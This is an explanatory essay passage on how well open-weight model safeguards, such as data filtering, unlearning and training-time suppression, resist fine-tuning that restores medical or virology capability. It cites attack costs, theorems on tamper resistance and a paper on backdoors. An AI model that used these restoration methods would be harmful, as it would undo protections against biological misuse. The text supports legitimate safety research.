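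Unlearning reduced the model's medical ability the most, but its effect was almost as easy to undo as that of filtering alone. So a developer can't use the model's performance at release to judge how long the loss will last.

Suppression during training made the attacker use about 20 times as much text as filtering alone, raising the amount from about 100,000 tokens (the length of a novel) to 2.09 million (about 20 novels). That is still very little, and a graphics card that performs 10^14 operations a second could train on it in a few minutes. These figures are much lower than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the attacker here only had to match a small model's ability to predict medical papers, and that model was not an expert in medicine.

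### Does missing knowledge guarantee slow learning?

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that removing information about a capability from a model doesn't guarantee that the capability is hard to restore. One of their examples is a model that multiplies its input by a single weight, *a*. Every input is either 1 or −1, and the right answer is the input itself. If the developer releases the model with *a* = 0, it always outputs 0, which reveals nothing about the right answer. But one gradient descent step of the right size changes *a* to 1, which makes the model always correct.

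Different sets of weights can also compute the same function, and some learn faster than others. Rosati and colleagues report that, in attacks of about 300 steps on the *Deep Ignorance* models, the choice of weights alone could erase the advantage of filtering. Their attacks were much shorter than 10,000 steps, and they don't conclude that filtering is useless. They argue that a guarantee of slow learning has to cover how the model learns as well as what it knows at release.

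### Permitted and forbidden answers share knowledge

Cryptographers can encrypt one file and leave another readable because the two are separate. Knowledge is harder to divide. Understanding how a virus enters a cell helps people design vaccines, but it could also help someone cause harm.

The table shows this overlap. Every method that made the model worse at medicine also harmed biology more than other subjects. Suppression during training was the most selective of the three stronger methods, but it still raised the loss for biology nearly four times as much as for other subjects.

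*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) says that training a model to forget hazardous material also damages its legitimate scientific skills, because the two share vocabulary and lines of reasoning. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) lists knowledge with both good and harmful uses among the main reasons unlearning can't be a complete solution. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) questions whether a developer can single out and remove a subject such as synthetic biology.

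A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by filtering a whole subject out of the training data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. But a model that knows no virology is of little use to a vaccine laboratory, which is why the developer wanted a lock instead. In computer security, removing the subject may not even be an option, since people who defend a network need to understand how others would attack it. Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can limit capabilities this closely intertwined.

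A dangerous capability might emerge from documents that are each harmless on their own. Language models can sometimes combine facts from separate documents and draw conclusions that none of the documents states. A filter that checks one document at a time could therefore remove every harmful document and still fail to keep the capability out.

### An approximate copy is good enough

A nearly correct secret key is worthless, but a model that has recovered 90% of its lost virology score may be almost as useful as one that has recovered all of it. The attacker can also measure the score during fine-tuning, keep whatever raises it and stop when the model is good enough. Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi, and Maiwald and colleagues all measured how much training it takes to fully match an unfiltered model, so an attacker who would accept a partial recovery would need less training than they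 reported.

An approximate copy is more useful for some tasks than others. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model has a 90% chance of giving correct advice on each. If the errors are independent, the advice will be right on all ten steps only about 35% of the time. Someone who can't tell which step went wrong may need many attempts. An expert could correct the mistakes but also has less need for the model.

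This makes it hard to define when a lock has failed. A cryptographer can count an attack as successful if it recovers the key, but a developer has to choose a score above which to treat the model as dangerous. Maiwald and colleagues note that nobody has yet developed a benchmark that links biological models' scores to real-world risk.

### A key can grow, but a published model has one size

Cryptographic definitions, including Kaneko's in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describe how security changes as the parameter λ grows, so strictly speaking they don't determine whether a single model with 7 billion weights is secure.

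For a key, this hardly matters, because a cautious developer can use 256 bits instead of 128 at almost no cost to honest users.

Some arguments about models also hold at any size. For example, Kaneko observes that anyone with the installer's examples can repeat the installer's training. Kaneko also gives a general lower bound on how many examples a learner needs, but notes that the bound is too loose to be informative for language models of today's size.

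A developer could try to strengthen a safeguard by making the model larger, but a larger model costs everyone more to run. In the experiments by Maiwald and colleagues, increasing the model from 150 million to 3 billion weights, a factor of 20, multiplied the computing needed to undo the filter by about 30 to 80. Six extra bits on a key would multiply the attacker's work by 64 without slowing the model.

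If that trend continued, undoing the filter on a model with 300 billion weights would cost roughly $10,000 to $70,000. This extrapolates from only one family of protein models, each trained once. The results for medicine are less encouraging for filtering alone. When Glarou and Jaggi made their models nine times as large, the text needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, from 130,000 to 100,000 tokens, so the computation needed grew more slowly than the model. With suppression during training, the text needed rose about fivefold, although they used slightly different settings for the largest model.

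### Is it worth raising the cost?

Some people conclude from such results that locks on weights are futile. The teaching costs measured so far are low, and they will fall as computing gets cheaper. If costs halved every year, for example, an attack that costs $20,000 today would cost $2,500 in three years. Only one person has to pay, because that person can publish the restored model for everyone else. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that controlling access to models or data may also be necessary.

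Others think it is worth making a dangerous capability even slightly harder to restore. Many people who would misuse a model that answers immediately won't collect thousands of documents and learn how to fine-tune. Someone who restores the capability for their own use may also have good reasons not to publish it. Even a delay of a year or two could give governments and laboratories time to prepare other defences. O'Brien and colleagues take this view of filtering, presenting it as one useful layer of protection among several.

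No known theorem rules out a safeguard that is hard to undo. The closest result is in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which studies defences that leave a model's answers unchanged but rewrite its weights so that fine-tuning progresses only in tiny steps. The paper proves that a broad class of these defences fails against an attacker who knows enough about the method. The attacker can restore fast training by adding to the model, and the amount needed grows only in proportion to the model's size.

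The theorem doesn't cover defences that work in other ways, and Rosati and colleagues recommend looking for them. They also distinguish determined attackers from people who might weaken a safeguard by accident, such as while fine-tuning a model for their own business. Slowing fine-tuning can still help prevent such accidents, even if it doesn't stop a skilled attacker.

How useful a safeguard is also depends on what other models people can download. If an equally capable open-weight model already answers advanced virology questions, an attacker can use that model instead of unlocking or retraining the safeguarded one. A safeguard is therefore most useful on a model that is clearly better than other open-weight models, and it becomes less useful when another developer releases an equally good model without one.
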